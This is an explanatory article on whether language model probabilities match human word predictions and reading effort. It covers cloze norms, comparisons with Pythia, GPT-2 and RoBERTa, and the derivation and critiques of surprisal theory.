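# Language models as models of human next-word prediction

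## Human prediction, language models and the claim that links them

People who hear or read the start of a sentence can often guess how it will go on. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something comparable by assigning a probability to every possible next unit of text, given the text so far. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, use those probabilities to estimate what people expect. Some psycholinguists and neuroscientists go further and treat language models as models of how the mind or the brain processes language.

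Researchers collected at least a hundred typed answers to the unfinished sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The most common were hive, swarm, bee, nest and wasp, in that order. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) gave the same fragment to Pythia, a family of language models that differ in size but were trained on the same text. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the five likeliest continuations were swarm, bee, "h", "was" and colony. The "h" is probably the beginning of hive, and "was" the beginning of wasp. A much smaller Pythia model also had swarm and bee at the top, followed by "new" and pest. The models' answers overlap considerably with the human ones, but hive, the most common human answer, ranks third at best in the models.

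### From tokens to the probability of a word

Fragments such as "was" turn up because most current models work with tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. About half of the human answers that Jacobs and Grobol studied were common words with their own token, and the rest split into two or more tokens.

To train a model, developers run a very large body of text through the network, which assigns probabilities to the next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It gives no credit for probability placed on plausible alternatives, such as another city when "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" continues with "Tupelo", an example from *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025).

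The quantity that training reduces is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding text})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 has about 10 bits. Perplexity, the usual measure of a model's accuracy, is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token over a text, and lower values mean better predictions. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text about as well as a system that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every step.

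When a word is split into several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, and its surprisal is the sum of the token surprisals. Suppose a model gives "was" a probability of 0.2 after the bee sentence, then gives "p" a probability of 0.5 once "was" has been added. The probability of "wasp" is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and its surprisal is 2.32 + 1 = 3.32 bits, which equals $-\log_2 0.1$.

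Most vocabularies attach the blank space to the front of a token, so this calculation doesn't mark where a word ends. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) illustrates the problem with "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". Under the multiplication rule, "matron" can therefore never be more likely than "mat", although it is plainly the better word here. The low probability that "mat" should get falls instead on the next word, "in", which has to compete with "ron". The probabilities of all possible words can also add up to more than 1. Oh and Schuler propose counting the space after a word as part of that word. This also matches reading more closely, because someone who sees "mat" followed by a blank already knows that the word is not "matron".

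### Measuring what people expect

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) starts from the difficulty that nobody can observe the probabilities in a reader's head, if there are any. The traditional substitute is the cloze task, which W. L. Taylor introduced in 1953. Participants see an unfinished text and supply the next word. The share who give a particular word is its cloze probability. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) reprints a set of three openings that lead to the word "glasses": "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", "She looks very different when she has to wear" and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Across the 216 sets of this kind in the experiment, participants supplied the intended word about 91%, 20% and 1% of the time, in that order.

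The cloze task measures low probabilities poorly. With a hundred respondents, an unusual word and an absurd one both score zero, and Oh and Linzen estimate that reliably separating two improbable words would take many millions of participants. Researchers therefore turned to counting word sequences in a large collection of text. An n-gram model, the older kind of language model, estimates the probability of *banana* after "I purchased a" by dividing the number of times the four-word sequence occurs in the collection by the number of times the three-word sequence does. These models typically look back only one to four words and are of little use for sequences that never occur in the collection. Neural language models appeal to researchers largely because they mostly remove both limits.

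Other methods record how people respond to a word when they reach it. In self-paced reading, the participant presses a key to reveal each new word, and a computer records the time between presses. Eye tracking records where a reader's eyes rest on a text and for how long. These rests, called fixations, typically last 200 to 250 milliseconds, and readers skip many words.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage changes with electrodes on the scalp. Its most useful signal for studying word prediction is the N400, a negative deflection that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it using sentences such as one in which somebody spreads warm bread with socks. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity, so it shows where activity occurs much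 more precisely than when. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records from electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain and, according to the review *Linguistics and human brain*, has high resolution in both time and space. Its participants are patients whose surgeons have implanted the electrodes for medical reasons.

EEG experiments on reading usually show one word at a time in the middle of a screen, for 400 to 1,000 milliseconds each. This is slower than ordinary reading, and the reader cannot skip words or look back. In *Prediction in reading*, a review of about forty years of experiments, Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024) warn that the slow pace may encourage readers to guess deliberately, which they do not do in ordinary reading.

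### Whether people predict at all

For a long time, many researchers doubted that people predict upcoming words. A sentence can continue in endlessly many ways, and most contexts narrow down the next word only weakly. A reader who kept guessing would mostly be wrong, so waiting for the word might take less effort. One reply is that readers can predict something about the next word without predicting the word itself. In "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a kite", few readers could foresee "fly", but most could expect a verb at that point.

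The best-known positive evidence comes from listening. In 1999 Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide showed people a scene with a boy, a cake and several inedible objects while they heard either "The boy will eat the cake" or "The boy will move the cake". Listeners who heard "eat" looked at the cake sooner, before they had heard the word "cake". Other laboratories have replicated this many times. *Everyday Language Exposure Shapes Prediction of Specific Words in Listening Comprehension* describes a later, similar experiment that used a sentence about the sun going behind a cloud. Its pictures could include a clown, because "clown" starts like "cloud", and the researchers concluded that listeners had predicted the sound of the word as well as its meaning. The weakness of these designs is that the pictures give listeners a short list of candidates, which readers of a page of text don't have.

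The effects of predictability on reading are well established. Readers skip predictable words more often and look at them for less time, and the N400 shrinks as cloze probability rises. But these responses all occur at or around the word itself, and they fit two different accounts. On the pre-activation account, the reader has already retrieved "kite", or some of its meaning, sound or spelling, before the word appears. On the integration account, the reader has retrieved none of this in advance, and "kite" is simply easy to combine with a breeze, a boy and the outdoors once it appears.

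Telling them apart requires a response that comes before the word. In 2005 Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas looked for one at the English indefinite article, which is "a" before consonants and "an" before vowels but means the same either way. After "the boy went outside to fly", 86% of people continue with "a", and after "a" 89% continue with "kite". If "an" produces a larger N400 here, its meaning cannot be the reason, so the reader must have expected a word beginning with a consonant. DeLong and her colleagues reported such an effect, graded by cloze probability, and the study became a standard citation for pre-activation.

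*Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 participants. At the noun, the N400 differed by 2.22 microvolts between cloze probabilities of 0% and 100% (95% confidence interval 1.76 to 2.69). At the article, the difference was 0.29 microvolts, with an interval that includes zero (−0.08 to 0.67). Further analyses suggest that an article effect may exist but is probably far smaller than the original one. These results seriously weaken the idea that readers routinely pre-activate the sound of the next word. They are weaker evidence against prediction in general, because a reader who sees "an" can still expect a kite, as in "an old kite". Experiments in Dutch and Spanish, where words before a noun can reveal its grammatical gender, have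 also produced some evidence for pre-activation.

Wong and colleagues conclude that readers do predict, but mostly by partly activating several candidate words and their features at once, and seldom by committing to a single word. Committing to the wrong word should slow readers down, and eye-movement studies have found little sign of this. Prediction also seems to depend on how often it succeeds. In a self-paced reading study by Trevor Brothers and colleagues, the speed advantage of predictable words shrank when fewer than a fifth of the predictions encouraged by the texts were correct.

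Language models can also help separate processing before a word appears from processing once it has appeared. Surprisal is calculated for the word that appeared, while entropy is the average surprisal over all the words that might appear, so researchers can compute it in advance. With four equally likely continuations, entropy is 2 bits, and with one near-certain continuation it is close to zero. Whether readers slow down in proportion to entropy remains unsettled, partly because most studies compute it over the next token instead of the next word, which underestimates it. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, instead estimated it by sampling 512 whole words at each point. On the larger of their two self-paced reading datasets, this more than doubled entropy's contribution to predicting reading times.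 On the eye-tracking data, entropy added little with either method.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Researchers who use language models to study human next-word prediction may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a model's probabilities are a usable measure of how predictable a word is to people. A stronger claim is that models predict as people do, with the same candidate words, the same degree of confidence and the same mistakes. The strongest is that models compute as the brain does.

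Researchers mostly test the claim about measurement by asking whether language models' probabilities forecast reading times or brain responses, so they also rely on surprisal theory, the proposal that the effort of processing a word increases with its surprisal. Nair and Oh found that GPT-2's probabilities forecast reading times better than cloze probabilities did on four of six measures. They still caution against replacing the cloze task on that basis, because the probabilities can forecast better for the wrong reasons.

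A model can predict reading times without predicting words the way people do. Probabilities from old n-gram models predict reading times quite well, even though people use far more context than the last four words. Today's large models differ from people in the opposite way, because they learn from far more text. According to Oh and Linzen, Meta's Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million by the age of 12. The model is therefore likely to give Tupelo a high probability where many readers wouldn't know which city to expect. Oh and Linzen also suspect, but have not tested, that such readers spread their expectations more evenly over plausible cities than a model does.

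Even if a model reproduced human guesses, its inner workings could be nothing like ours. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three models of similar size: GPT-2, a small Pythia, and RoBERTa, which was trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides. These models process text through a stack of layers, and for each layer the team calculated the probabilities the model would have given if it had stopped there. All three matched human cloze answers best at the last layer. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92. But Pythia's probabilities for the human answers rose gradually from layer to layer, while those of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed abruptly at the very end. Part of this difference probably comes from how each model represents words internally. Even so, if two systems reach nearly the same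 probabilities by different routes, we cannot tell from those probabilities which route, if either, resembles the brain's.

The claim about the brain therefore needs evidence of its own, and its defenders look for it in recordings of neural activity. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) stated the claim in the title of their paper, *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* lists what the brain and language models may share: representing each word by numbers that depend on its context, predicting the next word, and learning from the errors. This evidence is actively disputed. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* gives one rival explanation in its title, that properties of the speech people hear can explain results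 that others attribute to prediction.

Different predictions also don't reliably show that a model and a brain work differently. A machine that learned and computed exactly as a brain does, but had read 15 trillion words, would know facts that most readers don't, such as where Elvis was born. Its guesses would differ from theirs because of what it had read.

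## Whether language models guess the same words as people

The most direct way to test whether language models predict as people do is to give both the same unfinished text and compare the model's probabilities with the words people supply. How much this comparison can show depends on how well people's answers reflect what they expect.

### Collecting the human answers

Much of the recent work uses one collection of human answers, published in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (Peelle, Miller and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wrote sentences of eight to ten words, replaced the last word with a blank, and asked online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the first word that came to mind, "not the most interesting response". They showed each sentence to 105 people so that at least 100 usable answers would remain. They then corrected typing errors and merged variants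 by hand, changing about 1% of the answers.

Of the people who saw "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43% typed *hive*, 19% *swarm*, 9% *bee*, 8% *nest* and 6% *wasp*. The rest typed *beehive*, *sting*, *stinger*, *hornet*, *disease* or *yellowjacket*, or left the space empty. People agreed much more on "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", for which 94% typed *sour*. The entropy of the answers is 2.66 bits for the bee sentence, about the same as for a choice among six equally likely words, and 0.48 bits for the baby sentence.

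Whether people read or hear the openings makes little difference. In the German *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, the cloze probabilities of the most common answers had a correlation of 0.95 between readers and listeners.

A hundred answers per sentence are roughly enough to estimate how uncertain people are overall. In *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026) added the Peelle answers one at a time in random order and tracked the entropy. It had settled after 81 answers for 90% of the English sentences. They counted it as settled once each new answer changed it by less than 0.005 bits on average. This standard is lenient, because another hundred answers could still change the entropy by up to half a bit.

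A hundred answers are far too few to estimate the probability of rare words, which nearly always score zero. If a word has a true probability of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of a hundred people types it is about 10%. For a word with a probability of one in a million, the chance is about 0.01%, so the norms cannot distinguish the two words, although their surprisals differ by 10 bits. If one person does type the first word, its cloze probability becomes 1%, which is ten times too high.

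A cloze probability of zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to assign some small probability to words that nobody typed. Nair and Oh add 1 to every word's count and 200 to the total, so after 90 answers all of these words get the same probability, 1/290, which is a surprisal of 8.2 bits. To test how much this coarseness matters, they drew only as many sample words from GPT-2 as there were human answers and calculated its probabilities from those. GPT-2 then lost its advantage over cloze probabilities in predicting reading times.

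### What a typed word reveals about expectations

More participants would fix the problem of rare words, but they would not show that people type what they expect. The cloze task has no time limit, and participants must produce a word, while readers only have to recognise one. The task also collects only one answer per person. If 43% of people type "hive", every participant may have given it a 43% probability and answered at random in that proportion. Or 43% may have been sure of "hive" while the others were equally sure of something else. Researchers usually assume the first explanation without testing it. It is also possible that everyone types the word they think most likely, so that a slight shared preference for "hive" would look like certainty.

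Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, compared people's answers with the words that actually follow in written text. They took 300 four-word sentence openings from a trillion-word collection of English web pages and had 134 students continue them. After "He played a key", the next word on the web is "role" 94% of the time, but only 42% of the students typed it. After "In the winter and", the next word on the web is "spring" 66% of the time and "summer" 4%, while 40% of the students' answers were "spring" and 32% were "summer". The students' answers were more spread out than the web's. The students favoured familiar words, words that occur in many kinds of text, and words associated with something in the opening. That may be why 19% of students wrote "winter and fall", when people ordinarily write "fall and winter".

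This complicates any comparison with a language model, since training pushes the model towards the word frequencies in its training text. A model that had learned the web perfectly would give "role" a probability of 94% and disagree with the students.

Some of the differences between the students' guesses and the web frequencies do seem to reflect what readers expect. In a second experiment, 38 other students read sentences built from these openings, pressing a key for each word. Cloze probabilities helped predict their reading times even after Smith and Levy controlled for web frequencies, while web frequencies added nothing once they controlled for cloze. The evidence is modest, because the cloze effect was no longer statistically significant when they used a collection of books instead of web pages and added further controls.

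### Guessing every word of a podcast

The best-known evidence that people and models make similar guesses comes from Goldstein and colleagues (2022), who had 300 people guess the words of a 30-minute episode of the radio programme *This American Life* and recorded brain activity from other people listening to it. The guessers were split into six groups of 50, and each group guessed the words in one sixth of the story after listening to everything before it. Participants saw up to ten words of the transcript, typed the word they thought came next, saw the real word and moved on. This produced 50 guesses for each of about 5,000 words, including the small grammatical words that end-of-sentence tests leave out.

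On average, 28% of participants guessed a given word correctly. Always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The probability GPT-2 gave to each actual next word had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of participants who guessed it. For example, GPT-2 and most participants predicted "monkeys" as the next word in a sentence about a photographer who "threw down some cookies to try to entice the", and GPT-2 gave that word a probability of 0.82. The correlation was 0.46 when GPT-2 was given only two words of context, and it rose with more context until levelling off at about a hundred words.

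The correlation of 0.79 shows that people and GPT-2 found the same words easy and the same words hard to predict, but it covers only the word that the speaker went on to say, so it does not show that they found the same alternatives likely. People's most common guess matched GPT-2's most likely word in 49.1% of cases. Both were right in 27.6% of cases, which leaves 21.5% in which they shared the same wrong guess. Both were wrong in 54.7% of cases, so their wrong guesses matched about two times in five. This is a lot of agreement for a choice among thousands of words, though they gave different words in more than half of the cases where both were wrong.

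### Too little probability for human answers

*The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) compared three neural models with a public set of human guesses that Steven Luke and Kiel Christianson had collected. The models' predictions corresponded closely to the human ones, but the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words such as nouns and verbs. A correlation can miss this difference, because it does not change if a model halves every probability.

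Later work on the Peelle sentences found the same shortfall. These sentences are a harder test than the podcast because they stand alone and people's answers are mostly content words. For the bee sentence, the table shows each word's share of people's answers and where four models ranked it. The rankings come from Jacobs and Grobol and from an earlier paper by Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), *Large-scale cloze evaluation…*. A dash means the word was not among the model's five most likely words.

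| Human answer | Share of people | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hive | 43% | 5th (as "h") | 3rd (as "h") | 3rd | 3rd |
| swarm | 19% | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| bee | 9% | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| nest | 8% | – | – | – | – |
| wasp | 6% | – | 4th (as "was") | – | – |
| sting | 4% | – | – | – | 4th |

All four models predict words on the right topic but rank them in the wrong order. None puts "hive" first, and none has "nest" in its top five. Each model also has words in its top five that no participant gave, such as "pest" in the smaller Pythia, "colony" in the larger one and "spider" in RoBERTa. Some of these are adjectives ("new" in the smaller Pythia, "black" and "bad" in GPT-2), which are reasonable predictions of the next word because the text could go on to mention a black bee. But participants were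 filling a blank at the end of a sentence, which rules adjectives out, so some of the mismatch comes from the difference between the tasks.

The bee sentence is fairly typical. Jacobs and colleagues found that the smaller Pythia ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time. GPT-2 did so 49% of the time on the podcast, but there it had pages of context and many small grammatical words to predict.

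Buxó-Lugo and colleagues measured the agreement across all 3,085 sentences and about 52,000 different answers with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The best result was 0.452, for the final layer of the smaller Pythia. This is well below the 0.79 from the podcast, partly because the podcast figure covers whichever words the speaker used, including many that nobody could have guessed, and a model also scores well by giving those words low probabilities. In the Peelle data, every item is a word that at least one person thought of, so the model has to distinguish good answers from fairly good ones.

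Agreement was also lower for the less likely answers. The team attributes this partly to sparse human data. Words that one person in a hundred typed are all tied at 1%, and chance decides which of them appear at all, so even a perfect model of human expectations would agree poorly with people on these words. This explanation does not apply to the more popular answers, because a hundred responses are enough to estimate their probabilities reasonably well.

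Jacobs and Grobol found that language models gave these more popular answers much too little probability. Their best model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia trained on deduplicated text, reached a rank correlation of about 0.485. On average, it gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three out of four people typed. Its estimates were reasonable for answers that nearly everybody or almost nobody gave, but too low in between. Jacobs and Grobol counted only the first token of each answer, so the probability of "h" counts in full towards "hive", although other words start with it too. This favours the model, so the real shortfall is, if anything, larger.

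They also tested whether words that no participant gave, such as "black" and "new", accounted for the missing probability. They kept only the human answers and rescaled the model's probabilities for them to add up to 1, as the human shares do. The model's probabilities were still too low for most answers and, if anything, slightly too high for the most popular ones. The model also divides its probability differently among the answers people gave, so the end-of-sentence blank cannot explain the whole difference.

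### What larger models change

Jacobs and Grobol also compared Pythia models of different sizes. The rank correlation with human answers generally rose with the number of parameters. It also rose with longer training, but by less and less, and fell slightly at the very end. Larger models depended less on short, familiar word sequences. The team built a five-word n-gram model from Wikipedia, and its scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the probabilities from a 70-million-parameter Pythia and 0.44 with those from the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

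They then asked whether larger models come closer to people in meaning, even where the exact words differ. They listed the words most similar to each answer word, once using the sentences where people gave that word and once using those where the model did. The words closest to "bee" in the human data were "moth", "mosquito", "spider", "bug" and "bird". The largest model's list included four of these, with "insect" in place of "bird", and the 160-million-parameter model's list included three.

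Across all words, the overlap between the human and model lists of 20 nearest neighbours rose from 48.7% for the model with 70 million parameters to 49.8% for the largest. Overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists together, so both figures mean that roughly 13 of the 20 neighbours were the same. The increase is statistically significant but tiny, and with shorter lists model size made no significant difference. To keep the comparison fair, the team used the largest Pythia to measure similarity for both people and models. This probably raises the overlap for every model, because both lists depend on the same network's measure of similarity. A second measure, based only on which words turn up as answers to the same sentences, also tended to improve with size. Larger models match human answers somewhat better in meaning, but the shortfall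 in probability remains at every size tested.

None of these models is large by current standards, and much larger ones have a different problem, because they have learned facts and memorized text that most people don't know. Nor were any of them told to answer as a person would. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2024. They told it to simulate a hundred people of different backgrounds, cultures and ages, each completing the sentence with the first word that came to mind. Its entropy was closer to the human values than that of GPT-2, RoBERTa or a version of Meta's Llama 2. But the agreement depended strongly on the wording of the prompt and on how the team extracted the probabilities, and they advise against treating model and human answers as interchangeable. Entropy is also a weak test of whether two sets of guesses agree, because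 a model can be as uncertain as people and still favour different words.

Jacobs and Grobol found that larger models matched people's typed answers better, whereas earlier studies had found that larger models predicted reading times less well. They suggest that choosing a word to type relies more on meaning and distant context than reading does, and that reading may depend more on which words commonly follow one another. If so, a model could reproduce every cloze probability and still predict reading times poorly.

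## How surprisal theory turns a word's probability into reading effort

According to surprisal theory, each additional bit of surprisal requires the same additional effort from the reader, so a word's probability can be used to predict its reading time. A word with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, so it should slow the reader three times as much as a word with a probability of 1/2, which carries 1 bit, on top of the time that any word of its length needs. The two papers that founded the theory justify this rule by the work of processing a sentence's structure, with almost no role for guessing the next word.

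### Effort as the loss of possible analyses

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, assumed that readers apply the rules of their grammar directly, that frequent structures are easier than rare ones, and that readers use all information as soon as they get it. An Earley parser processes a sentence word by word and keeps every grammatical analysis that still fits. Hale gave each grammar rule a probability estimated from 500 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*.

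Hale's main example is "the horse raced past the barn fell". Most English speakers take "raced" as the main verb and expect the sentence to end at "barn". When they reach "fell", they have to accept another structure, in which somebody raced the horse past the barn and the horse fell. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its beginning suggests a structure that a later word rules out. In his account, the reader has considered both structures all along, and "fell" is hard because it eliminates the one that held most of the probability.

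To quantify this, the parser adds up the probabilities of all analyses that fit the words so far. Hale defined a word's surprisal as the logarithm of the total before the word divided by the total after it. His small grammar assigns at most 1 bit to each of the first six words and about 5.9 bits to "fell". He also compared "the banker told about the buy-back resigned" with a version that has "who was" before "told", which rules out the misleading structure early. This lowers the surprisal of "resigned" from 6.7 to 5.9 bits, a small change in the right direction.

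Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, which the journal *Cognition* published in 2008, reached the same formula without committing to a particular grammar. Levy described understanding as a spread of probability over complete analyses. A complete analysis contains all the words of the sentence, including those still to come, together with their structure or meaning. "The girl saw the boy with a telescope" has two, since either the girl or the boy may have the telescope. Each new word makes the reader revise the probabilities, and Levy proposed that the effort equals the size of the revision. He measured it by relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

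$$D = \sum_T P_{\text{new}}(T)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{new}}(T)}{P_{\text{old}}(T)}$$

The sum runs over the analyses $T$ that remain possible after the new word. If the word doesn't change their probabilities, every ratio is 1 and $D$ is zero.

Suppose three analyses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the next word fits only the last. The probability of that analysis rises from 0.02 to 1, so the update is $1 \times \log_2(1/0.02) = 5.64$ bits. The word's surprisal is also 5.64 bits, because the word could appear only if the third analysis was right and so had a probability of 0.02.

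If the word fits the second and third analyses, its probability is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and its surprisal is 3.32 bits. The probabilities of these analyses rise to 0.8 and 0.2, ten times their previous values. The update is $0.8 \times \log_2 10 + 0.2 \times \log_2 10$, which is also 3.32 bits.

The match holds in general because a new word multiplies the probability of every surviving analysis by the same factor. Write $P(T)$ for the probability of an analysis before the sentence starts, and $P(w_1 \dots w_k)$ for the total probability of all analyses that begin with the first $k$ words. After $k$ words, a surviving analysis has the probability $P(T)/P(w_1 \dots w_k)$. One more word changes only the denominator, so for every survivor

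$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(T)}{P_{\text{old}}(T)} = \frac{P(w_1 \dots w_k)}{P(w_1 \dots w_{k+1})} = \frac{1}{P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_k)}$$

This ratio does not depend on $T$, so its logarithm can move outside the sum. The new probabilities left inside add up to 1, so $D = -\log_2 P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_k)$, the surprisal of the new word.

Levy's result resolves the old doubt about whether guessing would be worth the effort. A reader who only updates an interpretation never has to guess a word, because expectations about words are implicit in the analyses the reader is already weighing. Unlikely words take more effort to read because they change the interpretation more.

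### Where the equality breaks down

The proof shows only that surprisal equals the size of the update, not that a larger update takes more work. A reviewer of Levy's paper pointed out that changing a number by a lot need not be harder than changing it by a little. Levy replied that the brain plausibly represents these probabilities as levels of activation, so that larger changes in probability mean larger physical changes, which use more resources.

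The proof also assumes that the reader keeps every possible analysis. People probably keep only a few, so surprisal would approximate the size of the update rather than equal it. Levy expected the approximation to be good, because research on computer parsing suggests that a handful of analyses usually have most of the probability.

Finally, the equality holds only if each complete analysis includes the exact words. In *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024) state this as the assumption that only one word sequence conveys each meaning. If analyses contain only grammatical structure, surprisal splits into two parts, as *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) explains. One part is the update over structures. The other, called reconstruction information, is the surprisal the word still has after the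 reader has updated the structure. For example, suppose a reader is certain that a noun comes next and gives "cat" a probability of 1/8 and "ferret" 1/1024. Neither word changes the reader's beliefs about the structure, so the update is zero for both, and their surprisals of 3 and 10 bits are entirely reconstruction information.

Misspelled words can test whether reading effort follows surprisal or the change in the reader's beliefs. Readers would hardly ever expect the letters "langauge", so their surprisal is very high, but most people see at once which word the writer meant. *Comprehension effort as the cost of inference* reports a self-paced reading experiment with misspelled words in which effort followed the change in beliefs rather than surprisal. This result supports Levy's idea that effort comes from updating an interpretation, but it counts against surprisal as the measure of that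 effort. Misspellings are a special case, though, and the two quantities are usually closer in text without errors.

### A cost or a head start

Many psycholinguists explain the effect of predictability more simply, by proposing that a reader who expects a word can do some of the work on it in advance. In the simplest version, which Smith and Levy (2013) describe in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, the reader makes one guess before each word, choosing words in proportion to their probabilities. A wrong guess adds a fixed delay and a correct one adds none, so average reading time falls in a straight line as probability rises.

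If the delay is 100 milliseconds, lowering a word's probability from 1 to 0.5 adds an average of 50 milliseconds to its reading time. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.005 adds only half a millisecond. Under surprisal theory, both steps add the same reading time, because each halves the probability and so adds 1 bit of surprisal.

The accounts therefore differ most for unlikely words. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) note in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* that surprisal theory predicts infinite reading effort for a word with a probability of zero, whereas the head-start account predicts only that the word is read without help. Defenders of surprisal theory therefore have to assume that readers never rule a word out completely. The curve that Shain and colleagues measured is close to logarithmic, which favours surprisal theory over a head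 start that grows in proportion to probability.

Several processes can produce a logarithmic curve, so the curve does not prove that readers update a set of sentence analyses. In Dennis Norris's model of word recognition, the eye supplies noisy samples of evidence at a steady rate until the reader is sure enough which word it is. Each sample adds a roughly constant amount to the logarithm of the right word's probability, so the time needed depends on the logarithm of the word's initial probability. Smith and Levy offer another explanation, in which people process words in small pieces, such as "can-" and "-dy" in "candy". The processing times of the pieces add up, just as the surprisals of a word's tokens do. Smith and Levy show that if the pieces are small enough, a logarithmic curve for whole words is almost inevitable.

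### Whose probabilities the theory means

Levy's formula describes a reader revising beliefs, so its probabilities must be the reader's own. He could not observe these, so he estimated them from grammars fitted to annotated text. He added only basic grammatical distinctions to the grammars, partly to avoid tuning the probabilities to match the reading times. Such a grammar has thousands of adjustable numbers, but converting surprisal to effort requires only one, the effort per bit.

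With the grammar fixed in this way, the theory makes predictions that experiments can show to be wrong. In German subordinate clauses, the verb comes at the end, after its subject, objects and other dependents. Theories based on memory predict that each additional dependent slows the reader at the verb, because the reader has to connect all of them to it at once. Surprisal theory predicts that additional dependents speed up reading at the verb, because each one gives more information about which verb is coming and when. According to Levy, reading experiments broadly favour surprisal here, although some results on English relative clauses suggest that memory demands also slow reading.

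Levy also pointed out that, in surprisal theory, the structures a reader builds affect effort only through the probabilities they give to words. He called this a causal bottleneck. Two models with the same word probabilities therefore predict the same reading times, even if one contains a grammar and the other only counts pairs of adjacent words. This lets researchers use probabilities from GPT-2, even though its internal workings are unlike any grammar that linguists have written.

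Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that the convenience has changed the theory. Hale's probabilities came from explicit claims about how people analyse sentences, whereas researchers now compare dozens or hundreds of neural models and keep those that fit best, with little argument that any of them resembles a reader. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues do not believe a system nobody understands can replace an account of what the mind computes. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, describes the same change but thinks their objection is too broad, because it would count against any measurement of a theory at this level of abstraction. He also thinks they offer no test that would classify a neural network, but not a probabilistic grammar, as a black box. His own complaint is about logic, and it would apply even if researchers understood the models perfectly.

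### A language model for every pattern of difficulty

Let $d(u \mid c)$ be the difficulty of a word $u$ in a context $c$, measured in any way as long as it is never negative. Cotterell turns these difficulties into probabilities:

$$q(u \mid c) = \frac{e^{-d(u \mid c)}}{Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_{u'} e^{-d(u' \mid c)}$$

Dividing by $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives

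$$-\ln q(u \mid c) = d(u \mid c) + \ln Z(c)$$

The surprisal of each word under $q$ equals its difficulty plus a constant that depends only on the context. Surprisal theory in its usual form allows each context its own baseline, so $q$ satisfies the theory exactly. One can construct such a $q$ for any set of difficulties.

Suppose a context has three possible words, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. The exponentials of the negative difficulties are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553. Dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, each 0.59 below the difficulty. If the difficulties had been 3, 2 and 1 instead, the same calculation would have given probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 and fitted just as well. No pattern of reading times can therefore contradict the theory unless $q$ is restricted.

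The construction has two conditions. First, a language model must give all finite texts a total probability of 1, so $q$ must not give any probability to sentences that never end. Cotterell proves that it doesn't as long as the difficulty of ending a sentence stays below some fixed limit. This is a safe assumption, because the amount readers slow down at the end of a sentence does not seem to grow with its length. Second, the argument needs the separate baseline for each context. A stricter theory, with effort exactly proportional to surprisal, would exclude some patterns of difficulty, but very few in ordinary reading data, where only one word follows each context. A model could match that word's difficulty and give the remaining probability to words that nobody read.

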